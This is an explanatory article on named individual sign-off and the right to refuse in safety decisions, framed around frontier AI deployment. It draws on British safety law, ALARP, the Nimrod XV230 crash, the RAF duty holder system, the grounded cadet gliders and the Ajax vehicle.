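# Named individual sign-off and the right to refuse in frontier AI deployment decisions

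## What it means to make one named person answerable for a safety decision

Under named individual sign-off, a hazardous activity may not begin or continue until one identified person has accepted the risk in writing. Military aviation, spaceflight and the manufacture of medicines have versions of it. British banking has a similar arrangement, in which senior managers are personally answerable for defined parts of the business. In the stronger versions, the person who signs, called the named signer, also has a right to refuse, which is a formal power to withhold the signature. If the signer refuses, the activity stops unless someone else uses a stated override.

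Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face a safety decision whenever they deploy one. Deploying a model means making it available to the public, to selected customers or only inside the company. The leading labs publish safety frameworks that set out how they assess severe risks and decide whether to develop or release a model. Some frameworks identify the approving officers, who at Anthropic are a Responsible Scaling Officer together with the chief executive. For any release, an outsider can ask who signed off on the decision and whether that person could have refused. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because people sometimes sign for things they had no power to stop.

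### Five relations to one decision

In a hypothetical case, a car ferry is in port with a newly repaired bow door. The fitter who repaired it is responsible for the work. The company's operations director is accountable for the result. If the door leaks at sea, the board and perhaps a court will expect the director to explain why. The captain has the authority to decide whether to sail. A marine surveyor has a right to refuse, because the ship may not leave until the surveyor signs a certificate for the door. The company's safety adviser, who thinks the fitter rushed the job, has only a right to advise or object. The adviser can write a memo and insist that it goes on file, but the ferry can still sail.

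If the adviser goes home, the ferry still leaves on time, but if the surveyor goes home, it stays where it is. This test distinguishes their positions better than job titles do, since a company may describe both people as giving "safety sign-off".

One person can hold several of these positions at once, and the skipper of a small fishing boat may hold all five. Problems tend to arise when different people hold them. An operations director who hears about the repair only after the ship has sailed is accountable for a decision someone else made. A surveyor whose refusal to sign can be overruled by the managing director has less power than the certificate suggests, and it then matters a good deal whether the managing director must sign the override by name. In an AI lab, the researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities are responsible for the tests, but unless the lab's rules provide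 otherwise, they may have no more power over the release than the adviser who writes a memo.

### Organisations and individuals in British safety law

British law uses the term "duty holder" in two ways. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main safety statute, the duty holder is usually an organisation. *Legal responsibilities of employers*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, assigns organisations the duties to assess risks, arrange precautions and consult staff. Board members are "collectively responsible" for leadership on safety, even where one director has taken charge of safety. In British defence, by contrast, a duty holder is a person, appointed by name, who answers personally for risk to life in a defined area.

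Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, prosecutors can still charge a director, manager or similar officer of an ordinary company, as well as the company itself, if it commits a safety offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Courts can fine or imprison the offender, and can disqualify them from running companies for up to fifteen years. According to HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, consent and connivance both imply that the person knew the facts and made a decision on them. For neglect, it can be enough that the person ought to have known the facts, so directors cannot avoid liability by arranging the business so that bad news never reaches them.

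Liability under section 37 depends on a person's real authority rather than their job title. In *Armour v Skeen*, a court convicted a Scottish council's director of roads, who had never written the departmental safety policy that the council had asked for. In *R v Boal*, a case under a parallel provision on fire safety, the appeal court set aside the convictions of a bookshop manager who ran only the day-to-day business. The judge said the provision "is not meant to strike at underlings". Penalties can be light even after a death. British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* reports that a court fined a nursery manager £2,000 in October 2022 after finding that a toddler's death was attributable to the manager's neglect.

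Gross negligence manslaughter is a far heavier charge, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales, lists what prosecutors must prove:

- the defendant owed the victim an existing duty of care;
- the defendant negligently breached it;
- a serious and obvious risk of death from that breach was reasonably foreseeable;
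- the breach caused the death;
- the conduct was "truly exceptionally bad", so bad as to deserve criminal punishment.

The offence no longer applies to organisations, which face a separate charge under a 2007 Act, as CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains.

Manslaughter is the most serious criminal charge a signer could face, and it bears hardest on one who knew of the risk. In *R v Rose* (2017) the Court of Appeal quashed an optometrist's manslaughter conviction and held that a jury must judge the risk of death on what was known at the time of the breach, not on what the defendant would have found out by doing the job properly. So a signer who relies on other people's tests and never asks for the results may have an answer to a manslaughter charge that a signer who read them and went ahead does not. However, the court accepted that a failure to act in the face of clear warnings could still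 be manslaughter, and under section 37 ignorance may itself be the neglect.

Defence is a special case because the 1974 Act binds the Crown, but prosecutors cannot charge the Crown under it. HSE can instead issue a Crown censure, which its *Enforcement procedures for crown bodies* describes as an administrative procedure for cases where the evidence would otherwise have been sufficient to prosecute. HSE's *Proceeding against Crown employees* confirms that prosecutors can charge individual Crown servants under section 7, which requires employees to take reasonable care for themselves and others. HSE has given reassurances that it will not abuse this power. On paper, an officer in the Ministry of Defence (MOD) is therefore more exposed to prosecution than the ministry is.

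Only part of the defence role is law. MOD's *Aviation Duty Holder*, the regulation that defines the role for military flying, attributes to each holder "a personal legal duty of care" towards subordinates and the public. That duty rests on common law and the 1974 Act, under which commanders owe a duty of care whether or not they are duty holders. The ministry's own rules add the rest: the appointment by name, the power to decide how much risk to accept, and the provision that a duty holder whose objection is overruled cannot be obliged to accept the risk. The ministry can rewrite those rules, and the regulation is in its thirteenth issue. A company that set up a similar role by internal policy could rewrite it just as freely.

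### What the signer accepts

The signer accepts whatever risk remains after precautions, and British regulators have terms for how much may remain. One is "tolerable risk", which means risk that people will live with for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone controls it and keeps it under review. The word "tolerable" came into regulatory use through the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and HSE described this use of the word as new.

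HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, with yearly benchmarks for an individual's chance of death:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE proposes a limit of one in 5,000 a year on the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site. It warns that this criterion may not suit very different kinds of hazard, and it treats all the figures as guidelines. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Britain has roughly thirty million workers, so one death per 1,000 workers a year would mean 30,000 deaths from accidents annually, whereas HSE counted 126 in 2025/26.

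Even when a risk is under the limit, in the tolerable region, it must also be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the duty holder must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth in money. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

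Most decisions never reach arithmetic, because inspectors compare the precautions with recognised good practice. Calculation comes in for high hazards and for new technology where good practice does not yet exist. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE guidance kept by an association of pipeline operators, works through a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people. Analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. A worker who was always on site and certain to die in the blast would face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from it, which is inside the tolerable region, so the ALARP question arises. The draft's money values are out of date. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. Counting deaths only, and leaving out discounting, the benefit of removing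 the risk altogether is:

20 deaths × £2,264,000 × 1/100,000 a year × 25 years = £11,320

The company then multiplies the calculated benefit by a disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The checklist's example uses 10, which gives a cost ceiling of £113,200. A £60,000 process change that removed the risk would cost more than five times its calculated benefit, but the company would still have to make it. With a factor of 3, the ceiling would be £33,960 and the company could decline.

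The likelihood matters just as much. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the ceiling at a factor of 10 would be over £1.1 million. UKOPA's checklist warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. It does not accept a calculation as the only proof of ALARP, or allow one to be used to justify an intolerable risk. A technology with no accident record has no measured frequency to put into the calculation, so the answer depends on somebody's judgement.

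Somebody therefore has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and that decision is separate from the analysis. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to allow the remaining risk, made by a person with the authority to do so. In slides on its risk management process, MOD (2019) lists risk acceptance as a separate procedure from evaluating the risk and whether it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An analyst can finish the evaluation without having the authority to accept the risk.

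The signer bases the decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The signer therefore accepts the risk only within the limits of that use and setting, called the operating envelope. A certificate for a ferry on a sheltered estuary does not cover the open sea. Likewise, a signer who accepts the risk of giving a model to fifty selected customers has not accepted the risk of giving it to everyone.

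### One name or many

When a group approves a deployment, each member can assume that another has read the test results, and after an accident each can truthfully say they assumed so. A person who must answer for the decision alone has a reason to read the results, and everyone with bad news knows whom to tell. A required signature also changes who has to do the persuading. Doubters on a committee that is already moving towards launch have to win it over, but a signer who is unconvinced can simply withhold the signature. MOD applies similar reasoning to military flying, keeping the duty holders' reporting line separate from the ordinary chain of command to create "beneficial tension" between safety and delivery. These are predictions about how people behave under pressure, and accident inquiries have been able to check them.

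The argument against naming one person is that it can shield everyone else from blame. After a disaster the organisation has a culprit ready, while the people who cut the maintenance budget or set the launch date keep their jobs. Sensible candidates may foresee this and decline the post. HSE warns its inspectors that poorly judged prosecutions could lead senior managers to refuse explicit responsibility for safety. Those who do accept may sign because they trust the people who prepared the evidence, since no one can read all of it for a complicated system. Signing also doesn't give them control over the causes of harm. Many people shape design, staffing and training over years, and the signer often arrives at the end, when the only choices left are to approve or cause a delay.

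## The Nimrod crash and Britain's military aviation duty holders

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a talk to an oil industry conference, Haddon-Cave (2013) described the aircraft's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another compartment. They sent a mayday call and turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not have saved the aircraft, because the fire had started in a part of the fuselage that they could not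 reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

The aircraft was lost after fuel escaped, most probably by overflowing during the refuelling, and touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. Enemy fire played no part. The executive summary of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design changes. The manufacturers fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in 1989. By the time of the crash, the flaws had been in the aircraft for between 17 and 37 years. Three organisations had worked between 2001 and 2005 on a document meant to find them.

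### A safety case signed on trust

The document was a safety case, which new rules made compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD team that managed the Nimrod fleet carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000.

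BAE's analysts had to list the hazards and assess each one. They left 40% of them "Open", meaning that work remained to be done, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had given them a risk category. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air ducting, was both. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had listed the source of the fire that would later destroy XV230, but nobody had properly assessed it.

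At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete. According to the summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The MOD team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task, also signed without reading them carefully. The team then categorised H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable". A senior officer who later looked up the hazard would have found that reassuring label and no sign that the work behind it was missing.

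Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that have little reason to read a long technical report closely. The belief persisted even after a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the crash. No one can test that conclusion, but H73 makes it easier to accept, since the analysts had already written down the ignition source and needed only to finish assessing it.

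The review singled out ten people for significant criticism. Three worked at BAE, three in the MOD team and two at QinetiQ. The other two had run the Defence Logistics Organisation, one after the other. It was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while the safety case was being prepared.

### What the delegations lacked

The ministry already issued letters of delegation, which gave named individuals authority over airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. But in Haddon-Cave's account, the organisation around them had diluted their responsibility. He told the oil industry that it had become difficult to work out "who was responsible or accountable for what". Safety committees had multiplied, and control of decisions and budgets had moved away from the people who knew the aircraft best. Aerossurance notes that managing airworthiness had become a part-time duty.

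Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry redraft the letters as "Letters of Airworthiness Authority" and make clear that airworthiness was a separate area of responsibility and that a person who delegated authority over it remained responsible for it. The first point keeps airworthiness from becoming one more item on a busy officer's list. The second stops a senior officer from assuming that signing a letter ends their own responsibility. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an annex to a 2012 audit, sets out the recommendation beside the ministry's reply.

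Haddon-Cave also recommended that each service have three clearly identified duty holders for its flying: one at the top, one in the command that operates the aircraft and one at the unit. A new independent regulator would give them their authority, and engineers in airworthiness posts could speak to the regulator without going through their chain of command. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations.

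The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened on 1 April 2010. Haddon-Cave had wanted it to own each aircraft's safety case, which he proposed renaming a "Risk Case". The ministry kept the old name and made a duty holder the owner, with the MAA auditing the cases. Carr and Allan (2012) wrote in *The Military Aviation Authority's Approach to Defence Aviation Risk Management* that risk to life was now "clearly owned by those responsible for the people at risk". On the Nimrod, a support team had decided that H73 was tolerable. Under the new arrangement, a commander whose own crews fly in the aircraft makes that decision, with advice from the engineers who answer for the design.

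### Three levels of duty holder

The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1020* (2014) sets out the rules for aviation duty holders. Its update history dates the current text, Issue 13, to November 2024. No later issue had appeared by May 2026, when the Authority (2026) scheduled the regulation for routine review in the 2026/27 financial year and announced an investigation of the duty holder arrangement.

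Only two sentences of RA 1020 are regulation in the strict sense. One requires duty holders to manage air safety actively, through a safety case, so that risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The other makes each service chief a duty holder and requires the chief to appoint the other duty holders by name. Everything else is either an "acceptable means of compliance", which describes what people should do, or guidance. Several of the duty holders' protections against pressure are in the guidance.

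| Level | Who holds it | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | The head of the Navy, Army or RAF, by virtue of the post | The Defence Secretary |
| Operating | A two-star officer, such as an air vice-marshal | The senior duty holder |
| Delivery | Usually the commander of an air station | The operating duty holder |

The operating duty holder owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in the area. Operating and delivery duty holders have a right of direct access to the duty holder above them.

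A service chief becomes a duty holder automatically, but candidates for the other two levels have to qualify. The service sends the MAA a nomination with detailed terms of reference and evidence that the candidate is suitable, and the MAA decides whether to endorse it. The candidate must have supervised flying as a middle-ranking officer, and previous command of an aviation unit or of air operations is highly desirable. The MAA took these criteria directly from *The Nimrod Review*. The candidate attends a Duty Holder Air Safety Course before starting, and formally acknowledges and accepts the responsibilities.

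The wording of the role seems to make people take it seriously. In the pilots' forum thread *MAA Military Air Safety Conference*, S-D reported that a conference speaker had said of it, "It scared the life out of my wife".

Each holder also appoints a senior operator, a chief air engineer and managers for airworthiness and maintenance. A station commander cannot personally check a gearbox, so these specialists make sure that someone who answers to the holder has checked it. When responsibility for a safety case passes to someone else, the service must review the whole case, so the new holder can find out what the last one accepted.

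### Separation from command

Duty holders, such as air vice-marshals and station commanders, answer for safety outside the ordinary chain of command but still receive other orders through it. Under the MAA's guidance, commanders continue to direct what the forces deliver, but they "will not direct, nor attempt to influence" a duty holder's decisions on air safety. For example, a superior can order a station commander to have twelve crews ready by March, but may not tell that officer, as duty holder, that the risk of training them so quickly is tolerable.

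However, RA 1020 contains no rule on appraisals, promotion or removal from post, so a duty holder's next job may still depend on officers inconvenienced by a refusal.

Duty holders' main power is to stop routine flying, and they have a duty to use it if they identify a risk to life that is not "demonstrably" as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the people who want to fly. Flying should stop if nobody can show that the risk is acceptable, even if an engineer cannot show that a part will fail.

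The duty depends on what the holder knows, however. Hazard H73 was listed in 2004 but labelled "Tolerable", and a duty holder who trusted the label would have had no reason to ground the fleet. Well-informed people can also disagree about the test, even after examining the same crash. The coroner at the Nimrod inquest recommended grounding the fleet until engineers had made certain repairs, but Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP. A duty holder may have only an afternoon to settle the same kind of question.

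### A refusal under the rules

In an invented case, the RAF has 20 transport helicopters at one base. Group Captain Hale, the station commander, is the delivery duty holder, and Air Vice-Marshal Marsh is the operating duty holder. Engineers find cracks in a tail-rotor part on two of the helicopters.

Hale stops routine flying the same day because nobody can yet show that the risk is ALARP and tolerable. Hale needs no one's permission to do this. The engineers then estimate how likely the part is to fail. A failure could kill everyone on board, so the risk is too serious for Hale's level and goes up to Marsh.

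Marsh's engineers report that an inspection after every five hours of flying would catch a crack in time. New parts for the fleet would remove the problem for £12 million, but they would take six months to arrive. Because nobody can supply them sooner, Marsh accepts the risk of flying with inspections until then and records the decision in the safety case. The five-hour limit becomes part of the operating envelope, and the helicopters fly again.

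Then the ministry's budget planners propose to put off buying the part for two years. The rules require them to show Marsh the proposal in time for Marsh to explain how it would affect safety. Marsh objects personally. The objection is recorded in both the budget process and the safety case, and for as long as it stands it must remain prominent in the planning papers, where the MAA can also see it. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Charter* also provides for the regulator itself to report to the Defence Secretary when inadequate resources threaten air safety.

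The planners still want to defer the purchase. Under the means of compliance, a named and authorised person of at least two-star rank, or the civilian equivalent, should own the decision to overrule the objection, and the ministry should record that person's name. A committee should not just note the objection. Major General Reid signs. Reid has the same rank as Marsh, but the rule does not require the overruling officer to outrank the objector. After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave had to work backwards to establish who had presided over the cuts. If one of these helicopters crashed, investigators could look up who had decided to go without the part.

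Reid's signature settles the spending, but it cannot oblige Marsh to accept the risk of flying. Marsh could decide that inspections are enough for two years, but concludes that they were acceptable only as a stopgap while the part was on order, because a £12 million purchase would remove the danger. Marsh therefore stops routine flying. Reid has saved the money, but the RAF has 20 helicopters it cannot use for training, which gives the planners a reason to look at the figures again.

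RA 1020 has no procedure for ordering Marsh to resume. The service chief, who makes the appointments, might replace Marsh with a more accommodating air vice-marshal. But the replacement would need the MAA's endorsement, and the change of owner would trigger a review of the safety case, which would include Marsh's objection.

### Overrides on operations

The position changes when the helicopters are on a military operation. Suppose three of them are abroad under an operational commander who wants to evacuate civilians from a besieged town. The flights would take nine hours, and nobody could inspect the helicopters after the first five.

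If there is time, the commander must ask Marsh for advice on the level of risk, ways to reduce it and alternatives. If Marsh decides that nine hours is acceptable for this task, Marsh has changed the operating envelope and owns the risk of the longer flights. If Marsh refuses to extend the limit, the commander can still send the helicopters, but must accept the risk personally and record the reasons. Marsh can take a serious disagreement to the Chief of Joint Operations, and either of them can refer it to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

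If an emergency leaves the commander no time to consult anyone, the commander orders the flights and justifies them to Marsh as soon as possible afterwards. The MAA treats 72 hours as the longest reasonable period for going beyond the normal limits, except in the most exceptional circumstances. If the flights would also break the MAA's own regulations and no compliant alternative exists, the commander must accept the risk before operations continue and consult the regulator as soon as practicable.

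All of this applies to the cracked part, not to danger from the enemy, which remains a matter for commanders throughout. A commander may have excellent reasons to fly with the cracked part, since people in the besieged town may die if the helicopters stay on the ground, and Marsh is badly placed to weigh that from a headquarters in Britain. So the rules let the commander override the refusal, but the commander then becomes responsible for the result.

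### Moving a risk up the chain

A companion regulation, RA 1210, governs the step in which responsibility for the problem moved from Hale to Marsh. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210* (2014) covers the ownership and management of risk to life. The change log of the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory article (RA) 1000 series* (2014) shows that the regulator issued a ninth version in 2025. Haddon-Cave had asked for one simple risk matrix across defence. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, RA 1210 supplied a four-by-four grid for plotting risks to life and a common risk register. The more serious the rating, the more senior the duty holder who has to own the risk.

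Critics of this arrangement point out that passing the risk from Hale to Marsh does not repair the cracked tail-rotor part. A risk matrix ought to help people decide whether a risk is intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. If they use it mainly to decide who should hold the risk, they can spend weeks passing a danger upwards and feel that they have dealt with it. The senior holder is also further from the hangar. Haddon-Cave found the same problem in the period before the Nimrod crash, and complained that decisions had moved away from the people with direct working knowledge.

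Defenders of the system can reply that a more senior holder has more means to act. Marsh can bid for the £12 million for new parts that Hale cannot find. RA 1020 provides that operating duty holders should have access to "all the levers necessary" to manage risk to life. A more senior holder also sees several fleets and can judge which needs the money most. Carr and Allan described a change in which risk belongs to those responsible for the people exposed to it, but that change would mean little if the owners of the risk lacked the means to act.

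That reply holds only if the senior duty holder uses the extra power. If Marsh had read Hale's report, signed it and changed nothing, the crews would have been in as much danger as before, and the critics would have been right. The ALARP test also doesn't loosen with seniority, so a risk that fails it for a group captain fails it for the head of the RAF too.

### What the auditors found

Haddon-Cave had asked for an independent audit once the new system was running. The first, in 2012, found that duty holders understood their role, but that smaller units had not yet fully adopted the ideas and the regulator had never been fully staffed. A second panel concluded in 2014 that the ministry had implemented the remaining recommendations as Haddon-Cave intended, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*. Both audits mainly tested whether the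 ministry had done what it promised, which is easier to establish than whether flying had become safer.

The third audit revealed more about the experience of being a duty holder. Forward (2017), in *MAA External Audit Panel 2017 Report*, described a week of interviews by nine specialists from British, French and German bodies. The panel reported that the duty holder model was "universally welcomed" and had improved safety. It based this on interviews and documents rather than accident rates, and the interviewees included five operating duty holders, who had reason to praise a system that gave them authority. But the same people complained freely about other things, so they seem to have spoken candidly.

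Some duty holders said that checking everyone who affected their aircraft was becoming unmanageable. This was worst for holders with several aircraft types, and the checking sometimes made it hard for them to command. They felt pressure to audit everybody, both from the regulator and because of their own legal exposure. Fear of prosecution can lead a holder to commission more evidence than anyone can read. The panel recommended that the MAA weigh the costs of this assurance against its benefits.

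Duty holders sometimes could not check the risks on shared or imported aircraft. Contractors and foreign governments managed some of these risks, and for legal or national reasons British holders could not see how. This left them "operating on the basis of trust alone". In an earlier purchase, Britain was buying three Airseeker surveillance aircraft, converted from American tankers, through a United States Air Force office that already managed a fleet of the same type. AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014) reported mounting frustration in that office as British officials kept asking for assurance about the design and an audit trail for the airframes. The Americans had long experience of flying the type and saw little need for the questions, but the Nimrod also had a long flying record before it crashed.

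Forward and the panel also saw signs of the paper safety that Haddon-Cave had attacked. Duty holders relied on "bow-tie" diagrams, which set out the possible causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other. The panel feared "hitting the target and missing the point", because the diagrams could make a safety system look healthier than it was.

Information did not flow well to the people who had to sign. Staff filed about 13,000 safety reports a year, more than the MAA had time to analyse properly. The MAA had good access to the duty holders' lists of risks, but the duty holders could not see the risks it had identified. Some interviewees felt they had no safe way to raise a disagreement about compliance short of the "nuclear level", their term for an operating duty holder confronting the head of the MAA. Others worried that duty holders were coming to rely on the MAA's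 audits to catch whatever they had missed. QinetiQ's presence had similarly reassured the Nimrod team.

In October 2019 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) held a conference to mark ten years since the review. The MAA's *Strengthening Air Safety* records that military speakers credited the duty holder system and the MAA itself with clear benefits. Because the MAA was reporting on its own success, the problems speakers admitted carry more weight than their praise. They wanted better understanding between aircrew and engineers, and a stronger safety culture among staff who saw no direct connection between their work and flying. They also warned that short-term fixes made under financial pressure can increase risk if they stay in place, which is what Marsh feared about two years of inspections.

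### The grounded gliders

The duty to stop routine flying has been tested on a large scale at least once. In 2014 the RAF halted flying in its air cadet gliders, which gave teenagers their first experience of flight, because it could not show that the gliders were airworthy. The Ministry of Defence (2017) outlined the sequence in its reply to a request for the papers. In December 2013 the MAA audited the organisation that managed the gliders' airworthiness. In January and November 2015, after the halt, the duty holder's headquarters issued notices approving a return to flight for limited numbers of motor gliders that had been through a recovery programme. The MAA wanted the airworthiness organisation ready for another full audit by December 2015.

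The RAF grounded a fleet for many months because of missing proof, without waiting for a crash, and then let aircraft back a few at a time, which is how the rules should work. But duty holders were already in place by 2012, and the gliders kept flying with cadets on board until after an outside audit. This order of events suggests that the regulator found the problem before the duty holders did.

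It was also easy to be strict about cadet gliding. No operational commander had both a need for the gliders and the power to override the decision, and the people affected were teenagers who missed their flights. Grounding an aircraft in heavy use during a war would be a much harder test for a duty holder.

### Deaths under the new system

People have continued to die in accidents that a duty holder was supposed to prevent. On 3 July 2012 two Tornado jets crashed over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three airmen. The Press and Journal's *MoD failures led to Moray Tornado crash* reported that the inquiry found 17 contributory factors, including "ineffective" supervision and the failure to fit a collision warning system. A duty holder can object to missing equipment like this, or stop routine flying because of it, but the Tornados were still flying without the system.

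The Red Arrows, the RAF's display team, lost two pilots in 2011 and an engineer in 2018. In August 2011 Jon Egging crashed after a display, and the inquiry concluded that the forces in a tight turn had probably impaired him. That November Sean Cunningham's ejection seat went off by accident while his jet was on the ground, and the parachute failed to open. The engineer, Jonathan Bayliss, died as a passenger at RAF Valley in March 2018, when a jet stalled too low to recover while its pilot was practising for an engine failure.

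The ejection seat accident shows the limits of the role most clearly. Overtightening a bolt in the seat could stop the parachute from opening, and the manufacturer, Martin-Baker, had not warned the RAF. The company pleaded guilty to a safety offence, and in 2018 a court fined it £1.1 million. A duty holder was personally answerable for the risk to life in that aircraft but could not have weighed a danger that the supplier had not disclosed. The RAF was in the same position in 2004, when BAE did not disclose that its assessment of the Nimrod's hazards was unfinished.

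The number of deaths the system has prevented would be hard to estimate from accident figures. Britain's combat operations in Afghanistan ended in 2014, and the armed forces now fly fewer aircraft than they did in 2006, so deaths might have fallen even without duty holders. The Military Aviation Authority said in an air safety report, written soon after the 2014 audit, that shortages of qualified and experienced people had kept some organisations under closer supervision.

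The Ministry of Defence has nevertheless extended the idea beyond aircraft. Its *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 5 Supervision Contracting and Control Activities* (2023) authorises everyone responsible for controlling a defence activity to pause or stop it when the risk is no longer ALARP and tolerable. A later version, *JSP 815 Element 5 Supervision contracting and control activities*, provides for formal duty holding where an activity carries a credible and foreseeable risk to life and the ministry considers the other statutory arrangements inadequate.

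## The Ajax armoured vehicle: assurances from named leaders that proved wrong

By 4 November 2025, the Ministry of Defence had extended its rules on stopping unsafe activities beyond aircraft. That day, a minister asked five senior people about the safety of the Army's new armoured vehicle, Ajax. They reassured the minister, who announced the next day that Ajax had reached the standard for a first deployment. Before the end of the month, 33 soldiers had reported symptoms after operating it, and the minister had suspended its use in training.

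Ajax is a family of six tracked vehicles built by General Dynamics. The Ministry of Defence lists a turreted version with a 40mm cannon, a personnel carrier and four others for command, engineering, recovery and repair. The Army ordered 589 vehicles in 2014. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), later defence reviews gave Ajax more roles and made the Army more dependent on it. It therefore became more awkward with each year of delay to say that the vehicle wasn't ready.

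### Early injuries and the Sheldon review

The Army's trials team raised concerns about noise and vibration in late 2019. In a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty said these concerns did not appear in the programme's quarterly reports until March 2021. By then soldiers had been reporting symptoms of hearing loss for seven months.

General Dynamics had supplied a calculator that estimated how long a crew could safely stay in the vehicle in given conditions. It relied on figures from early trials and took no measurements itself. In September 2020 scientists at the ministry's own laboratory found an error in the company's measurements, which meant that crews might have been overexposed and harmed even if they had kept within the calculated limits.

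The ministry stopped the trials in June 2021. According to a ministerial statement carried by UK Defence Journal, a safety panel had to be satisfied before independent testing could restart. The panel consisted of "Duty Holders" from the ministry, General Dynamics and the test track, together with independent advisers. Duty Holders were therefore involved in Ajax four years before the readiness announcement, although the statement did not name them.

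In December 2021 a Ministry of Defence review found failings in how people had handled the health and safety concerns. According to the ministry's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, this led the Defence Secretary to commission a wider inquiry from Clive Sheldon, a barrister. Sheldon and his team interviewed about 70 people. His *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023) made 24 recommendations. The ministry accepted 15 outright and the other nine in principle.

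Sheldon found that people had been reluctant to raise genuine problems and that their seniors had sometimes been reluctant to listen. He also criticised the conflicting priorities of the senior responsible owner, the official answerable for delivering the programme. An official who has to bring a late vehicle into service has an obvious reason to hope that each new safety problem is minor.

### Five reassurances in a day

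The Army resumed training on Ajax in 2023 and worked towards "initial operating capability", the status a first squadron needs before it can deploy on operations. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, later told MPs that Ajax had met all the criteria on 23 July 2025 and that the Army had declared the capability on 15 September. Obese-Jecty said outsiders knew of the earlier declaration only because it was written on a cake shown in a General Dynamics promotional video.

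Pollard made the public announcement on 5 November, according to *Ajax Vehicles*, a written answer to Parliament (Pollard, 2026). Some accounts give 6 November.

The fullest account of the day before comes from Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in large engineering projects whose independent review the ministry published on 30 November 2026. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Simcock as writing that Pollard took "the unusual step" of asking five office-holders for reassurance about the safety risk. Pollard had earlier given MPs two shorter lists of the people who had provided written assurances.

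| Account | Office-holders |
|---|---|
| One answer by Pollard | Chief of the General Staff (the head of the Army); acting National Armaments Director (the head of defence procurement) |
| Another answer by Pollard | Chief of the Defence Staff (the head of the armed forces); National Armaments Director |
| Simcock's review | Senior responsible owner; Commander of the Field Army; Chief of the General Staff; Deputy Chief of the General Staff; National Armaments Director |

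The lists may cover different letters and conversations, and it is unclear whether all five people on Simcock's list replied in writing. Still, a minister who had specifically sought personal assurances could not afterwards give Parliament one consistent list of who gave them.

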